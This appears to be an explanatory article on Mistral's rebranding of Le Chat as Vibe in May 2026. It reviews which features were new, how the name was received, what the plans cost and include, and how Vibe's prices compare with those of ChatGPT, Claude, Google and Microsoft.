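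When the run ends, the result appears in the sidebar as an unread conversation. The manager can read the draft, ask follow-up questions and change the request for the following week. The manager can also pause the schedule without deleting it, which would be useful once the machine is on sale.

Approvals are harder to handle, because there may be nobody at the screen at nine on Monday. If the scheduled request includes posting the update to Slack, the agent will normally need approval before it can finish. The manager can avoid this by switching on "Always allow" for that function in the connector's settings. But the setting applies to every message posted with that function, so the agent could post a draft with the wrong launch date before anyone has read it.

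Mistral recommends using unattended runs for tasks that only read and summarise. The manager would therefore schedule the research and the draft, then check the result and post it by hand. This takes a few minutes each week but gives the manager a chance to catch the model's mistakes before the sales team sees them.

When Mistral introduced scheduled tasks, they also could not respond to events. If the supplier announced another delay on Tuesday, Vibe would not look for it until the following Monday unless the manager asked or had set up a daily run. Mistral said it might add event-based triggers. In November 2026, it still listed scheduled tasks as a public preview.

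## The renaming on 28 May 2026: what was new and what was not

Mistral announced the new name on 28 May 2026 at its AI Now Summit, held at the Carrousel du Louvre in Paris. Most of what it presented that day as Vibe was already in use. Paying customers had had Work Mode in Le Chat for a month, and developers had been using the command-line agent for almost six months. The rest was new, and some of it was not ready.

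### The summit

Vibe was one of three main announcements. VentureBeat treated another, Mistral for Industrial Engineering, as the centrepiece. This product combines language models with models that predict physical behaviour, such as how a new wing design will perform, in seconds instead of hours. Its first partners are Airbus, BMW and ASML. The third announcement was a 10-megawatt data centre at Les Ulis, south of Paris, which is part of Mistral's case for European control of AI. Mistral's *AI Now Summit 2026* (2026) covers Vibe between the other two and gives it far less space than the industrial product. The event lasted 12 hours, according to its sponsor Sail Reply (2026), and the founders' presentations, in which Lacroix introduced Vibe, took up nearly an hour. Van Gilst (2026), who attended, found that the day was mostly about partnerships and was disappointed to hear so little about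 new models and technology.

### Mistral's reason for the change

Lacroix told the audience that more capable models, Medium 3.5 in particular, had prompted the change. Staff who used the coding agent for harder and harder tasks had found that it could work outside the terminal and, in his words, "didn't need to be limited to code".

This is plausible, because little in the agent's basic loop is specific to programming. An agent that can search files for a delivery date can also search emails for one if it has a connector to the mailbox. The coding agent's release notes from March 2026, reproduced in NewReleases' *pypi mistral-vibe 2.6.0*, also fit Lacroix's account. They mention components named "vibe-work" and "vibe-work-harness". One change added the current date to the model's standing instructions. An office agent needs the date to work out what "last week" means in an email. The component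 names suggest that Mistral was building its office agent on the coding tool at least a month before it announced Work Mode.

Lacroix explained why Mistral extended the coding agent to office work, but not why the company didn't keep the name Le Chat. One likely reason is that "chat" describes the kind of product Mistral wanted to move beyond. An agent that prepares a report every Monday morning, for example, does much of its work outside a conversation.

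Vibe had also replaced another product, Mistral Code, before it replaced Le Chat. Mistral's company timeline lists "Mistral Code. (later Vibe)" under 4 June 2025. Mistral Code was a programming assistant for large companies, available in VS Code and the JetBrains editors. According to The Decoder's *Mistral Code is an enterprise-focused vibe coding assistant*, it combined four models, one each for code completion, code search, agent tasks and chat. Vibe's agent needs only one model, so the switch simplified the product as well as the branding.

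### What carried over for users

On the morning after the summit, Le Chat had a new name, but users had little else to relearn. The address was still chat.mistral.ai, and the old login still worked. According to Mistral, accounts, plans, conversations and saved content all carried over.

The chatbot also remained, as the Chat mode alongside Work and Code. Mistral said it would soon retire Chat and keep its history in Work, and it began doing so in September. Little changed for office users, and on the same help page Mistral describes Vibe Work as "the productivity mode you used in le Chat". Mistral also combined the separate documentation for Le Chat and the coding agent, and links to the old pages lead to the new ones, according to its *Changelog*.

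Companies that used Mistral Code had to install the new Vibe extension and sign in again, and Mistral offered no automatic way to transfer their settings or sessions. They could keep the old extension while they tried the new one.

### The features and their dates

The table lists the main features that Mistral presented on 28 May, starting with the newest.

| Feature | First available | New on 28 May? |
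|---|---|---|
| Code Mode on the web | After 28 May 2026, in stages | Yes, but not yet open to the public |
| Vibe extension for VS Code | 28 May 2026 | Yes, as the successor to Mistral Code |
| Editable plans in the CLI | 28 May 2026 | Yes |
| One name and licence for work and code | 28 May 2026 | Partly: paid plans had covered both products since 27 January |
| Scheduled tasks and skills in Work Mode | 28 May 2026 | Probably |
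| Work Mode | 29 April 2026 | No, but free users gained access |
| Cloud coding agents and parallel sessions | 29 April 2026 | No |
| Moving a coding session to the cloud | 29 April 2026 | No |
| Subagents, clarifying questions and slash commands in the CLI | 27 January 2026 | No |
| Coding agent in the terminal | 9 December 2025 | No |
| Custom connectors | 2 September 2025 | No |
| Deep Research | 17 July 2025 | No |
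| Search across company files and mail | May 2025, for Enterprise customers | No |
| Charts made from spreadsheets | 6 February 2025 | No |
| Canvas | 18 November 2024 | No |

Mistral released Work Mode and the cloud agents in late April, so they were not part of the May launch. The news feed on Mistral's website misleadingly dates the post that introduced them to 22 May, six days before the summit.

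Scheduled tasks and office skills are harder to date. The changelog first mentions them on 28 May. Reports on the April release by InfoQ, The Decoder and heise online describe Work Mode in some detail but mention neither, so both were probably new to most users in May, although developers had had skills in the terminal since January. Scheduling may have been the day's most useful addition for office workers, who had to start every task themselves in the Le Chat of 2025.

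The single licence gave subscribers a simpler explanation of what they were paying for, but it changed less than Mistral AI's announcement implied. The company put "one agent and one licence" at the top of its list of highlights. Paying subscribers had already had the coding agent since January, and according to The Decoder's *Mistral AI launches terminal-based coding agent Vibe 2.0*, the dollar prices were the same then as in May.

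Mistral also announced several "important updates" to the CLI, but most of them had been available since January or April, as the table shows. The exceptions are the editable plan and more detailed permissions, though the March release notes already mention improvements to "fine-grained" permissions. Developers who had kept the CLI up to date would have noticed the new VS Code extension more than any change in the terminal.

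### Announced but not yet usable

In its launch post, Mistral described Code Mode on the web as if anyone could use it. But when heise online tried Vibe on 29 May, it found only the Chat and Work tabs. According to Mistral's documentation, the web version would follow gradually. On 18 June, TestingCatalog (2026) still described the Code section as a feature it had spotted in development.

The delay mattered less to developers who already used the cloud agents, because they could start them from the terminal. The web page was mainly for people who wanted to avoid the terminal altogether, and they had to wait for it. TestingCatalog expected them to be its first users.

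Mistral was more open about the Slack trigger, which it promised for June. The trigger lets a team start a coding session from a conversation, whereas the separate Slack connector in Work Mode lets an agent read and post messages. For example, if a support worker posts a customer's complaint about a wrong delivery date and two developers agree in the replies on how to fix it, one of them can mention @Vibe in the thread and ask for the fix.

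According to Mistral's *Vibe Code Web for Slack*, the app reads the thread, looks for the matching GitHub repository, and asks the team if more than one could fit. It then starts a session in a cloud sandbox and posts a link so the team can follow the work. The developers don't have to copy the complaint and their decision into a new request.

In late November, five months after the promised date, the guide still had a notice saying the feature was in "progressive rollout" and would be available soon. Some teams may have had it by then. In early December, Mistral listed Slack among the places where Vibe runs.

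In its documentation for the launch, Mistral listed several other functions as planned but gave no dates for them. They included sessions that start from an event on GitHub, setup scripts for the sandbox, and notifications. It is surprising that notifications were still planned, because heise online had reported in April that cloud sessions notified users when they finished.

One possible explanation is that Mistral had replaced part of its cloud service in the meantime. According to the CLI's release notes from just before the summit, reproduced in NewReleases' *pypi mistral-vibe 2.11.1*, the new `/teleport` now carries over unsaved changes, "matching the legacy teleport". If Mistral was moving to a new system, it would have had to add some of April's functions again.

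### One agent or a merger?

Mistral's main claim for Vibe was that a single agent now handled both office work and code. Lacroix said that users of the web app and the CLI would have "the same connections, the same tools, the same understanding of who you are".

Suppose a customer emails the coffee machine company from the previous section because its website promised a delivery on a Sunday. A support worker asks Vibe to find the order, record the problem in Linear and draft an apology. A developer then asks Vibe to read the Linear entry and correct the date calculation. With two unrelated assistants, the company would have to connect each one to Linear, set its permissions and teach staff how it behaves. If Vibe works as Lacroix described, the company would do most of this only once.

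A shared agent can also save Mistral work, because an improvement in how the model chooses tools or recovers from a failed search can benefit both kinds of user. This matters to Mistral, which has far less money than OpenAI or Google and can less easily afford to develop several assistants at once. A list of new features would not show these benefits, so it would understate what Mistral was trying to do.

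The Decoder judged the launch "more merger than relaunch", noting that Le Chat had gained most of its features one by one over the previous year and that Vibe put them all under one brand. heise online also reported that the functions were "not entirely new", and Futurum Group's *Mistral AI Shifts to Full-Stack Strategy With Vibe and Industrial AI* (2026) called the change a consolidation.

The dates in the table support The Decoder's account. They also show that much of the merger had taken place before the summit. Subscribers could use both products on one plan from January, and one model ran both from late April, so on 28 May Mistral mainly gave the combined product a name.

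Mistral's description of a single agent is still reasonable as an account of how the software works. Mistral says the web version of the coding agent has the "same engine" as the CLI, and the "vibe-work" components suggest that the office agent shares its origin. But in May the product did not yet feel like one agent. Users first had to choose between Chat, Work and Code, and the launch post describes no way to hand a task from one mode to another. In the example, the support worker and the developer would have worked in separate tabs, linked by the Linear entry. They could have done much the same in April with Le Chat and the CLI.

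### Reactions to the name

"Le Chat" is French for "the cat" and a pun on the English word "chat". Mistral played on the cat meaning in January 2025, when it announced its deal with Agence France-Presse under the title "Purr-fectly informed". The name "Vibe" works in more languages but has two problems.

Mistral had already used the name "Vibe" for its coding assistant until 28 May 2026, and The Decoder commented that the new meaning added to the confusion. An article from March 2026 about installing Vibe is about a program for the terminal, while one from June may be about a chatbot on a phone. Someone looking for help with the office agent can easily find instructions for the wrong product.

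The other is "vibe coding". In notes on the coding agent, the blogger dsebastien calls the overlap "unfortunate but real" and traces the term to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who used it in 2025 for letting a model write code without reviewing the result. The association is odd for a company that sells to banks and manufacturers, and whose coding agent normally ends its cloud sessions with a pull request so that people can check its work.

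Some potential customers seem to have cared less about the new name than about what the product did and how long Mistral's promises would last. On Product Hunt, a site where people discuss new software, one user welcomed an assistant that could work across Gmail, Slack and Notion and planned to try it for weekly reports. Another asked whether Mistral had made a firm commitment to keep its models open. Neither mentioned the name, though two comments are weak evidence.

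In France, the old name persisted. In October, more than four months after the summit, Belfiore (2026), in *Mistral Vibe et vos données personnelles* on the technology site Clubic, still introduced Vibe as "le nouveau nom du Chat" (the new name of Le Chat). The same week, Linternaute announced in the headline of *Le Chonk* (2026) that "le Chat de Mistral" was back with a new model.

The cat also survived as a joke. In mid-June, X users spread word of a powerful but nonexistent Mistral model called Le Chaton Fat ("chaton" means kitten), with invented test results that put it ahead of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. According to Lellouche's *Le Chaton Fat* (2026), the joke became one of the most discussed subjects on X that weekend, in France and abroad.

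Mistral seems to have enjoyed this joke too. When it released Mistral Large 4 in October, it nicknamed the model "le Chonk", after internet slang for a fat cat. By December it was advertising Vibe as the coding agent for "chonky codebases", on a page still titled "Mistral Vibe (formerly Le Chat)".

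## What the four plans cost and include

When Mistral launched Vibe on 28 May 2026, it offered a free plan and three paid ones. Pro, for one person, cost $14.99 a month. Team cost $24.99 per user per month, and companies had to ask Mistral for the Enterprise price. Tax was extra. According to Mistral AI's *Prezzi*, the Italian version of its price list from mid-June, students paid $5.99 for Pro, a discount of about 60%. The Decoder had reported a 50% student discount at launch.

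Annual billing lowered the price of Team to $19.99 per user per month. Mistral AI's *How can I upgrade or cancel my le Chat subscription?*, a help page written for Le Chat, offers the same 20% discount on Pro, which would lower its price to about $11.99 a month. Customers can get a refund only if they cancel within 14 days of first buying the plan.

heise online gave higher prices in its launch report: €17.99 for Pro and €29.99 for Team. These are the listed figures with 20% VAT, the French rate, since 14.99 × 1.2 is 17.99 and 24.99 × 1.2 is 29.99. With Germany's 19% VAT, Pro would come to €17.84. The Decoder gave €14.99 and €24.99 and noted that Mistral adds tax. Mistral's own price list has the same numbers in dollars.

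### Were the prices new?

Mistral introduced the same four plans on 6 February 2025, with Pro at $14.99 and Team at $24.99, according to The Decoder's *Mistral AI's Le Chat update brings up to 1,000 words per second*. The Decoder also wrote of Vibe that "the pricing is new", which is wrong, at least for the prices themselves.

Reports from February 2025 disagree about the price of Team, which eWeek gave as $29.99 rather than $24.99. It's unclear why. Oliveira, in *Mistral AI pricing and plans guide for the UK*, found in August 2025 that Team cost $24.99 with monthly billing and $19.99 with annual billing. So annual billing doesn't explain the lower February price, unless Mistral cut its prices before August. eWeek's figure might include 20% tax, but then eWeek would have mixed prices with and without tax, because the $14.99 it gave for Pro doesn't include any.

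The plans' features and limits did change. In February 2025, Pro included unlimited messages and web browsing, according to SiliconANGLE. By August, messages were no longer unlimited, and Oliveira described a "soft cap" of about six times the free plan's usage. Mistral added the coding agent to Pro and Team in January 2026 without changing their prices, and added Work Mode in April. By June, free users also had a limited number of coding sessions.

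### Limits without numbers

Mistral describes most of the limits on its paid plans as multiples of the free plan's limits. Pro and Team users get up to six times as many messages, five times as many web searches and 40 times as many images. But the price list doesn't include the free plan's limits, so customers can't tell from it how much they are buying.

Mistral's price list gives the Pro message limit as "up to 6x free". Oliveira put the free allowance at roughly 20 to 25 messages a day in 2025. If that was right, a Pro user could send up to about 150. If Mistral later cut the free allowance to 10, the Pro limit would fall to 60 without any change to the price list.

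These multiples also predate Vibe. Mistral AI's *What is the difference between le Chat Free, Pro, Team, and Enterprise?* lists the same multiples for Le Chat and calls them "indicative". It also says that some free limits reset every three hours, and that the 40-fold allowance is for a whole day, with a 15-fold limit for any three hours. A user who needs many images for a presentation could reach the three-hour limit by mid-morning and have to wait.

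Agents make a message limit even harder to interpret. The product manager's launch update in the earlier example starts with one message but may take 20 steps, and Mistral does not explain in its price list how such a task counts toward the limit.

Free users can have up to five scheduled tasks, while paying users can have as many as they like within what Mistral considers fair use.

### Pro and Team compared

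The next table is based on Mistral AI's *Pricing* as of 3 November 2026. The monthly prices were the same as at launch.

| | Free | Pro | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly price before tax | $0 | $14.99 | $24.99 per user |
| Messages | Limited | Up to 6× Free | Up to 6× Free |
| Web searches | Limited | Up to 5× Free | Up to 5× Free |
| Image generation | Basic | Up to 40× Free | Up to 40× Free |
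| Flash answers per day | Not stated | 150 | 200 |
| Scheduled tasks | Up to 5 | Unlimited | Unlimited |
| Storage for libraries | Limited | Up to 15 GB | Up to 30 GB per user |
| Domain verification and data export | No | No | Yes |

For an extra $10 per user, Team gives a company twice the storage, 50 more fast answers a day, some tools for managing accounts and a single bill for all users. The Decoder concluded in May that Team's worth depended less on how much people used Vibe than on whether they needed these management tools.

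In November, Mistral's summary of the Team plan advertised "even higher limits" than Pro, but the detailed comparison on the same page listed identical multiples for messages, searches and images. Mistral gave a number for only one higher usage limit, on Flash answers, and that was in the list of frequently asked questions. Someone who bought Team to send more messages would probably be disappointed.

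Connectors may be a better reason to choose Team. Under Le Chat, Free and Pro users could connect Gmail and Google Calendar, while Team and Enterprise users could also connect Google Drive and SharePoint. Mistral now advertises more than 100 connectors on the free plan but still lists "knowledge connectors" under team and enterprise features. A company that keeps its documents in SharePoint may want to confirm that Pro supports it before buying Pro accounts.

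The data settings are also worth checking. In February 2025, Mistral excluded Team customers' data from model training by default, while Pro users had to opt out themselves, according to Data Phoenix. The 2026 price list lists several plans only as "opt-out."

The Enterprise plan covers private deployments and custom models, and Mistral publishes no price for it. Oliveira wrote that reports put the starting price at around $20,000 a month in 2025, but this estimate is second-hand and contracts vary widely.

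### A year for ten people

Suppose the coffee machine company wants Vibe for a department of ten. At the listed prices, a year would cost:

| Plan for ten people | Before VAT | With 20% VAT |
|---|---|---|
| Pro, paid monthly | $1,798.80 | $2,158.56 |
| Team, paid monthly | $2,998.80 | $3,598.56 |
| Team, paid annually | $2,398.80 | $2,878.56 |

The first column of prices applies to businesses that can reclaim VAT, and the second to those that can't. With monthly billing, Team costs $1,200 a year more than Pro before tax. Paying annually halves the difference to $600. If the department could also get the 20% discount on Pro, its Pro bill would fall to about $1,439 and the difference would rise to $960.

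Ten Team seats billed monthly cost $249.90 a month, so annual billing saves money only if the department keeps Vibe into the tenth month. Since refunds end after 14 days, a department that isn't sure its staff will use an agent could pay monthly at first and switch to annual billing later.

### Included usage and pay-as-you-go

Mistral limits coding sessions separately. According to Mistral AI's *Subscription*, each plan includes a monthly usage allowance that Vibe's coding agent shares with Mistral Studio and the API. Studio is Mistral's website for developers who build with its models. The API lets a company's own software send text to a model and receive the answer. If the company's website uses the API to answer customers' questions, those answers use up the same allowance as its developers' coding sessions. Work Mode is not on the list of services that share this allowance, so the manager's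 weekly update probably counts only towards the message limits.

Once the included usage runs out, the coding agent may stop until the next month unless the customer has turned on pay-as-you-go. Mistral has offered this option since January 2026, according to AIgazine. In August, Mistral still described it as billing per token, but by November customers had to buy credits in advance.

According to Mistral AI's *Billing*, the company emails administrators when a customer has spent 80% of its last top-up of these credits. When the credits run out, coding and API requests fail until someone adds money, unless the customer has set up automatic top-ups. Prepayment makes a surprise bill less likely, but an agent could stop halfway through a job.

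Companies can also set a monthly spending limit for the whole organisation and, according to Mistral AI's *Usage and limits*, a lower one for each workspace, so that one team can't spend everyone's budget. The limits apply before tax, while Mistral deducts credits with tax included. At 20% VAT, $100 of credits pays for $83.33 of usage, so a company with $100 of credits and a $100 limit would run out of credits before reaching the limit.

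### Which credits belong to which plan

The June price list did not mention API credits. By 23 October, Mistral AI's *Pricing* listed $25.50, $15 and $50, which could be monthly credits. The first two amounts are in separate feature lists in a section that covers both Pro and the student plan.

The $25.50 probably belongs to Pro and the $15 to the student plan, because the two plan names and the two lists appear in that order. But apart from that amount, the $15 list has almost the same wording as the Pro list from June, so it could be an older description of Pro. The $15 list also omits faster responses and the creation of spreadsheets and slides, which the longer list includes. If the $15 list is for students, they get less than full Pro, although Mistral says elsewhere on the page that verified students can get "Mistral Pro" for $5.99.

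The $50 is probably the rounded price for two Team users rather than a credit. It appears next to the counter for choosing the number of users, and two users at $24.99 each come to $49.98. Mistral does not list a credit amount for Team, although The Decoder reported in February 2025 that the plan included API credits.

Mistral also uses the word "credits" in two ways. In its documentation, credits are money that customers pay in advance, and the monthly allowance is called "included monthly usage". On the price list, "API credits" probably means part or all of that allowance.

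### How much coding $15 buys

Suppose a developer uses the agent to fix a bug like the one in the delivery program. The session takes 25 steps. The model reads an average of 40,000 tokens per step, or one million in total, and writes 20,000 in total. On Mistral Medium 3.5, reading costs $1.50 and writing costs 15 cents. At $1.65 per session, $15 pays for nine.

Caching reuses the processing of text from earlier steps, and Mistral charges up to 90% less for this repeated input. The last column of the table assumes that 80% of the input gets the full discount.

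| Model | Price per million tokens, input / output | Cost per session without caching | Sessions for $15 | Sessions with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium 3.5 | $1.50 / $7.50 | $1.65 | 9 | 26 |
| Large 4 | About $1.36 / $4.18 | $1.44 | 10 | 32 |
| Large 3 | $0.50 / $1.50 | $0.53 | 28 | 88 |
| Small 4 | $0.15 / $0.60 | $0.162 | 92 | 277 |

The prices for Medium 3.5, Large 3 and Small 4 come from Mistral AI's *Pricing* for developers, as of 23 October 2026. The price for Large 4 is an estimate. *Mistral Large 4 API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed it at $0.68 for input and $2.09 for output on 7 October, the day after its release. According to Mistral, the model was half price for its first two weeks, so the table doubles those figures.

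A smaller model is not always the better deal. If Small 4 needs several attempts to fix a bug that Medium 3.5 fixes in one, the developer saves less than the price difference in the table and has more failed work to review. Prices can also change during a subscription. In June, Small 4 cost $0.10 for input and $0.30 for output, and the output price had doubled by the end of August.

With $25.50, the developer could run 15 sessions on Medium 3.5 without caching, or 44 with it. If the developer instead spent $15 on prepaid credits, including 20% VAT, $12.50 would be left for usage, enough for seven sessions without caching.

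These numbers are hard to reconcile with the "all-day coding" Mistral advertises for Pro. A developer who runs three sessions at a time could complete nine in a day. Either the plan includes more coding than its API credits would buy, or subscribers can code all day only a few days a month. Mistral's usage dashboard has a category for "Vibe usage beyond quota", which suggests that the coding agent may have its own allowance. Subscribers can look up their included usage in their account settings, but the public price list does not show how much coding that usage covers.

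## Vibe's price compared with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot

Vibe Pro costs about $5 a month less than the closest plans from OpenAI and Anthropic. With annual billing, the team plans cost almost the same, at $19.99 per user per month for Vibe Team and $20 each for ChatGPT Business and Claude Team. Google and Microsoft sell much of their AI together with email, documents and storage, so their prices are harder to compare with Mistral's.

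### Plans for one person

ChatGPT Plus cost $20 a month in October 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *ChatGPT Plans 2026* (2025), which was updated that month. Subscribers can use OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model in both the office agent ChatGPT Work and the coding agent Codex, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits*. Anthropic's *Plans & pricing* lists the same monthly price for Claude Pro, whose office agent is Cowork. The Decoder reported in *Google overhauls its AI subscriptions at I/O 2026 with three tiers* that Google announced its current plans in May.

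The table shows US prices before tax. None of these plans has tools for managing other people's accounts.

| Plan | Price per month | Office agent | Coding agent | Connectors | Price as of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vibe Pro | $14.99 | Work Mode | Code Mode and CLI | Yes | 3 Nov 2026 |
| ChatGPT Plus | $20 | ChatGPT Work | Codex | Yes | 10 Oct 2026 |
| Claude Pro | $20, or $17 with annual billing | Cowork | Claude Code | Yes | 30 Nov 2026 |
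| Google AI Pro | $19.99 | Not at launch | Antigravity, a separate app | Google's own apps | May 2026 |
| ChatGPT Pro | $100, $200 or $500 | ChatGPT Work | Codex | Yes | Late 2026 |
| Claude Max and Ultra | $100 and $200 | Cowork | Claude Code | Yes | 30 Nov 2026 |
| Google AI Ultra | From $99.99 | Spark | Antigravity, a separate app | Google's own apps | May 2026 |

ChatGPT Go, at $8, and Google AI Plus, at $7.99, cost less than Vibe Pro, though both are basic plans. Vibe and ChatGPT both let free users try an agent for a limited amount of office and coding work. Anthropic offers Claude Code and scheduled tasks only to paying customers.

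The $20 plans also differ in which models they include. Claude Pro subscribers have to buy extra credits to use Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model. Max subscribers can use up to half of their weekly limit on it.

Mistral lists no fixed-price plan for heavy users, so a heavy user of Vibe Pro has to buy credits and the monthly bill varies. Anthropic and OpenAI offer heavy users plans with a known monthly bill. Anthropic's plans give little discount on usage. Max costs five times as much as Pro with monthly billing and includes five times the usage, and Ultra costs ten times as much for ten times the weekly usage. OpenAI started its $500 plan in September with 25 times the Plus allowance for 25 times the price. It has since doubled the plan's allowance for agent work, according to OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*.

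### Plans for companies

OpenAI and Anthropic now charge companies the same prices for their two kinds of seat. Anthropic's *What is the Team plan?* lists Standard and Premium seats, which a company can mix. Google separately sells Workspace, its office software with some AI included, and Gemini Enterprise, a platform for agents. Microsoft sells Copilot bundled with Microsoft 365 or as an add-on to it, according to its *Flexible Copilot plans for every organization*.

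Where the table shows two prices, the first is for annual billing and the second for monthly billing. Single sign-on lets employees log in with their usual company account.

| Plan | Price per user per month | Office agent | Coding agent | Connectors | Administrator tools | Price as of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vibe Team | $19.99 / $24.99 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Domain verification, data export, spending limits | 3 Nov 2026 |
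| ChatGPT Business, Standard | $20 / $25 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Single sign-on, usage reports, spending limits | Dec 2026 |
| ChatGPT Business, Premium | $100 / $125 | Yes | Yes | Yes | As Standard | Dec 2026 |
| Claude Team, Standard | $20 / $25 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Single sign-on, roles, spending limits | 9 Nov 2026 |
| Claude Team, Premium | $100 / $125 | Yes | Yes | Yes | As Standard | 9 Nov 2026 |
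| Google Workspace Business Standard | $14 / $16.80 | Simple automations | None listed | Google's own apps | Group policies, device management | 9 Sept 2026 |
| Microsoft 365 Business Standard with Copilot | $23.50, annual contract | Extra charge per task | Extra charge by usage | Yes | Usage reports, compliance and spending controls | 17 Nov 2026 |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot for large companies | $30 on top of Microsoft 365 | Extra charge per task | Extra charge by usage | Yes | As above | Late 2026 |
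| Gemini Enterprise Standard/Plus | From $30 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Advanced security, spending caps | Aug 2026 |
| Claude Enterprise | $20 plus all usage | Yes | Yes | Yes | As Team, plus audit logs | Nov 2026 |
| Vibe Enterprise | On request | Yes | Yes | Yes | Single sign-on, audit logs | 23 Oct 2026 |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | On request | Yes | Yes | Yes | As Business, plus detailed roles | Oct 2026 |

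OpenAI and Anthropic include single sign-on in their team plans, which cost practically the same as Mistral AI's, while Mistral AI lists it as an Enterprise feature. Without it, someone has to remember to close a separate Vibe account whenever an employee leaves, which is manageable in a company of ten but harder in one of 200.

The $20 seat for Claude Enterprise covers access only. According to Anthropic's *What is the Enterprise plan?*, customers pay for every token on top. Morph, which sells tools for coding agents, cites Anthropic's documentation for an average cost of $13 per developer for each day of using Claude Code. At that rate, 20 working days would cost $260, and the seat would be about 7% of the developer's $280 bill.

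Prices for Gemini Enterprise vary by edition and contract. *Google Targets AI Sticker Shock* (Gonzales, 2026) gives a starting price of $30 for the Standard and Plus editions. Google Cloud's (2026) price list for British public bodies has Standard at $35 and Plus at $60. The reseller PointStar says on its *Gemini Enterprise* page that both editions include Gemini Code Assist, the coding agent in the table.

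### Why list prices can mislead

The companies measure usage in different units, and most don't publish the amounts. Mistral, for example, gives its limits as multiples of a free allowance that it doesn't state. Anthropic has a five-hour limit and a weekly limit, and how quickly a customer reaches them depends on the model, the length of the chat and the size of the files. Google's Gemini app also has five-hour and weekly limits, based on how much computing each request needs. In Workspace, however, Google counts some features separately, such as the number of times a month that Gemini can match a user's writing style in Docs, according to Google's *AI Expanded Access*.

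A larger allowance may not let customers do proportionally more work, even within one company. When OpenAI doubled its allowances, it warned that customers might not complete twice as many tasks. Its Fast mode also uses up the allowance 2.5 times as quickly as Standard mode.

A buyer can get around this by running the same work on each product. For example, the product manager at the coffee machine company could have each assistant prepare the same launch update every day for a week and note how much of each allowance this used. The result would apply only to that kind of task, but would be more useful than comparing "up to 6x free" with "1.25x Pro".

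Google's $14 price includes email, video meetings and two terabytes of storage per person, so a company that already pays for Workspace gets the AI at no extra charge. A company that uses other office software would be paying for programs it doesn't need. Microsoft's business bundle includes Word, Excel and Outlook, but not the work of its Cowork agent. According to Microsoft's price page, "Advanced AI—work you hand off—is billed as you use it."

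That charge can be large compared with the subscription. HubSite 365's *Copilot Cowork Pricing* (2026) reports estimates of $1 to $3 for a light task, $4 to $7 for a medium one and more than $7 for a heavy one. If the manager's weekly update counts as medium, running it four times a month would cost $16 to $28, about the same as a month of Vibe Team for the manager.

Some plans also have a minimum or maximum size. ChatGPT Business requires at least two seats, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business general FAQ*, and is for companies with up to 200 employees. Claude Team covers 2 to 150 people. Claude Enterprise requires at least 20 seats when bought online and 50 when bought through Anthropic's sales team. A ten-person firm buying online would therefore pay for 20 seats, or $4,800 a year, plus charges for the tokens it used.

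Taxes and currencies also affect the comparison, especially for European customers. OpenAI warns that its prices vary by country, and Anthropic's figures are for US customers. Microsoft's *Flexible Copilot plans for every organisation* lists its larger business bundle at $32 in the US and £24.60 in Britain. European buyers can compare the totals at checkout, since a plan that is a few cents cheaper in dollars can easily be more expensive in euros.

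### A year for ten people

Suppose the coffee machine company wants an assistant for its department of ten people, who write little code. The table lists prices before tax and temporary discounts, all with annual billing except Vibe Pro.

| Choice for ten people | Price for a year | Office software included? |
|---|---|---|
| Google Workspace Business Standard | $1,680 | Yes |
| Vibe Pro, paid monthly | $1,798.80 | No |
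| Vibe Team | $2,398.80 | No |
| ChatGPT Business, Standard | $2,400 | No |
| Claude Team, Standard | $2,400 | No |
| Microsoft 365 Business Standard with Copilot | $2,820 plus agent tasks | Yes |
| Gemini Enterprise Standard/Plus | From $3,600 | No |

Choosing Vibe Team over ChatGPT or Claude would save the department $1.20 a year. Vibe Pro would save it about $600 a year but lacks the tools for managing a team. Workspace is the cheapest choice and also replaces the office software, but it offers less as an agent. Its price covers Gemini inside Google's programs and a tool for automating routine work, and its listed features don't include a coding agent.

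If each of the ten people gave Microsoft's Cowork one medium task a week, the department would run 520 tasks a year. At $4 to $7 each, these would add $2,080 to $3,640, bringing the year's total to between $4,900 and $6,460. Microsoft's bundle is therefore good value for people who want help inside Word and Outlook, but expensive for people who regularly delegate whole tasks.

For companies that already have office software, as most do, adding an assistant costs about the same from all five vendors. Microsoft normally charges $21 per user to add Copilot to a small-business subscription, but is charging $18 until the end of December 2026. The reseller Suitebriar gives a starting price of $20 for Google's add-on with higher AI limits. Vibe Team, ChatGPT Business and Claude Team all cost $20 to the nearest dollar.

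The calculation changes if two of the ten are developers who use a coding agent all day. With ChatGPT or Claude, the company could buy them Premium seats and keep eight Standard ones for $360 a month. Vibe Team would cost about $200 for all ten, leaving $160 of that budget for pay-as-you-go coding.

The bug-fix session priced earlier costs $1.65 with Mistral Medium 3.5, or about 57 cents with caching. The $160 would buy 97 to 280 sessions on top of Vibe's included usage, or between two and seven per developer per working day. Vibe is probably cheaper for teams that run fewer sessions than this. The Premium seats may be cheaper for teams that run more, although they also have weekly limits. This estimate assumes that Medium 3.5 needs no more attempts than its rivals to fix a bug.

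API credits can also offset the price of seats for companies that build their own software. Anthropic's *How is my Team plan bill calculated?* gives an example in which a team receives monthly credits of $20 for each Standard seat and $100 for each Premium seat. The department with two developers would therefore get $360 in credits, as much as it paid for the seats. OpenAI offers up to $500 a month in credits per workspace. These credits are worth a lot, but only to companies that already pay for API access.

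### What a $5 saving is worth

Vibe Pro costs one person $5 a month less than a $20 plan. If that person's work costs an employer $50 an hour, the saving equals six minutes of work. Noticing and fixing a single failed task can easily take longer.

Suppose an employee gives the agent 40 tasks a month, and each failure wastes 15 minutes. A product that succeeds one percentage point more often than another will avoid an average of 0.4 failures a month. That saves six minutes, which is enough to cancel the whole difference in price. Vibe could also be the product that succeeds more often, for example if its connectors suited the employee's work better than those of a more expensive rival.

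It is hard to find out which product succeeds more often. If a company tried 100 tasks on each of two assistants that both succeed about 80% of the time, their results could easily differ by up to ten tasks by chance. In a trial of normal length, a company could identify a clearly worse product, but not a one-point advantage. The argument is therefore a good reason not to choose by price, but it does not show which assistant to choose.

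The saved minutes also have to be useful. An employee who finishes six minutes early on a Friday may not do any more work, but the company still pays the $5. At a labour cost of $20 an hour, the same $5 would pay for 15 minutes of work.

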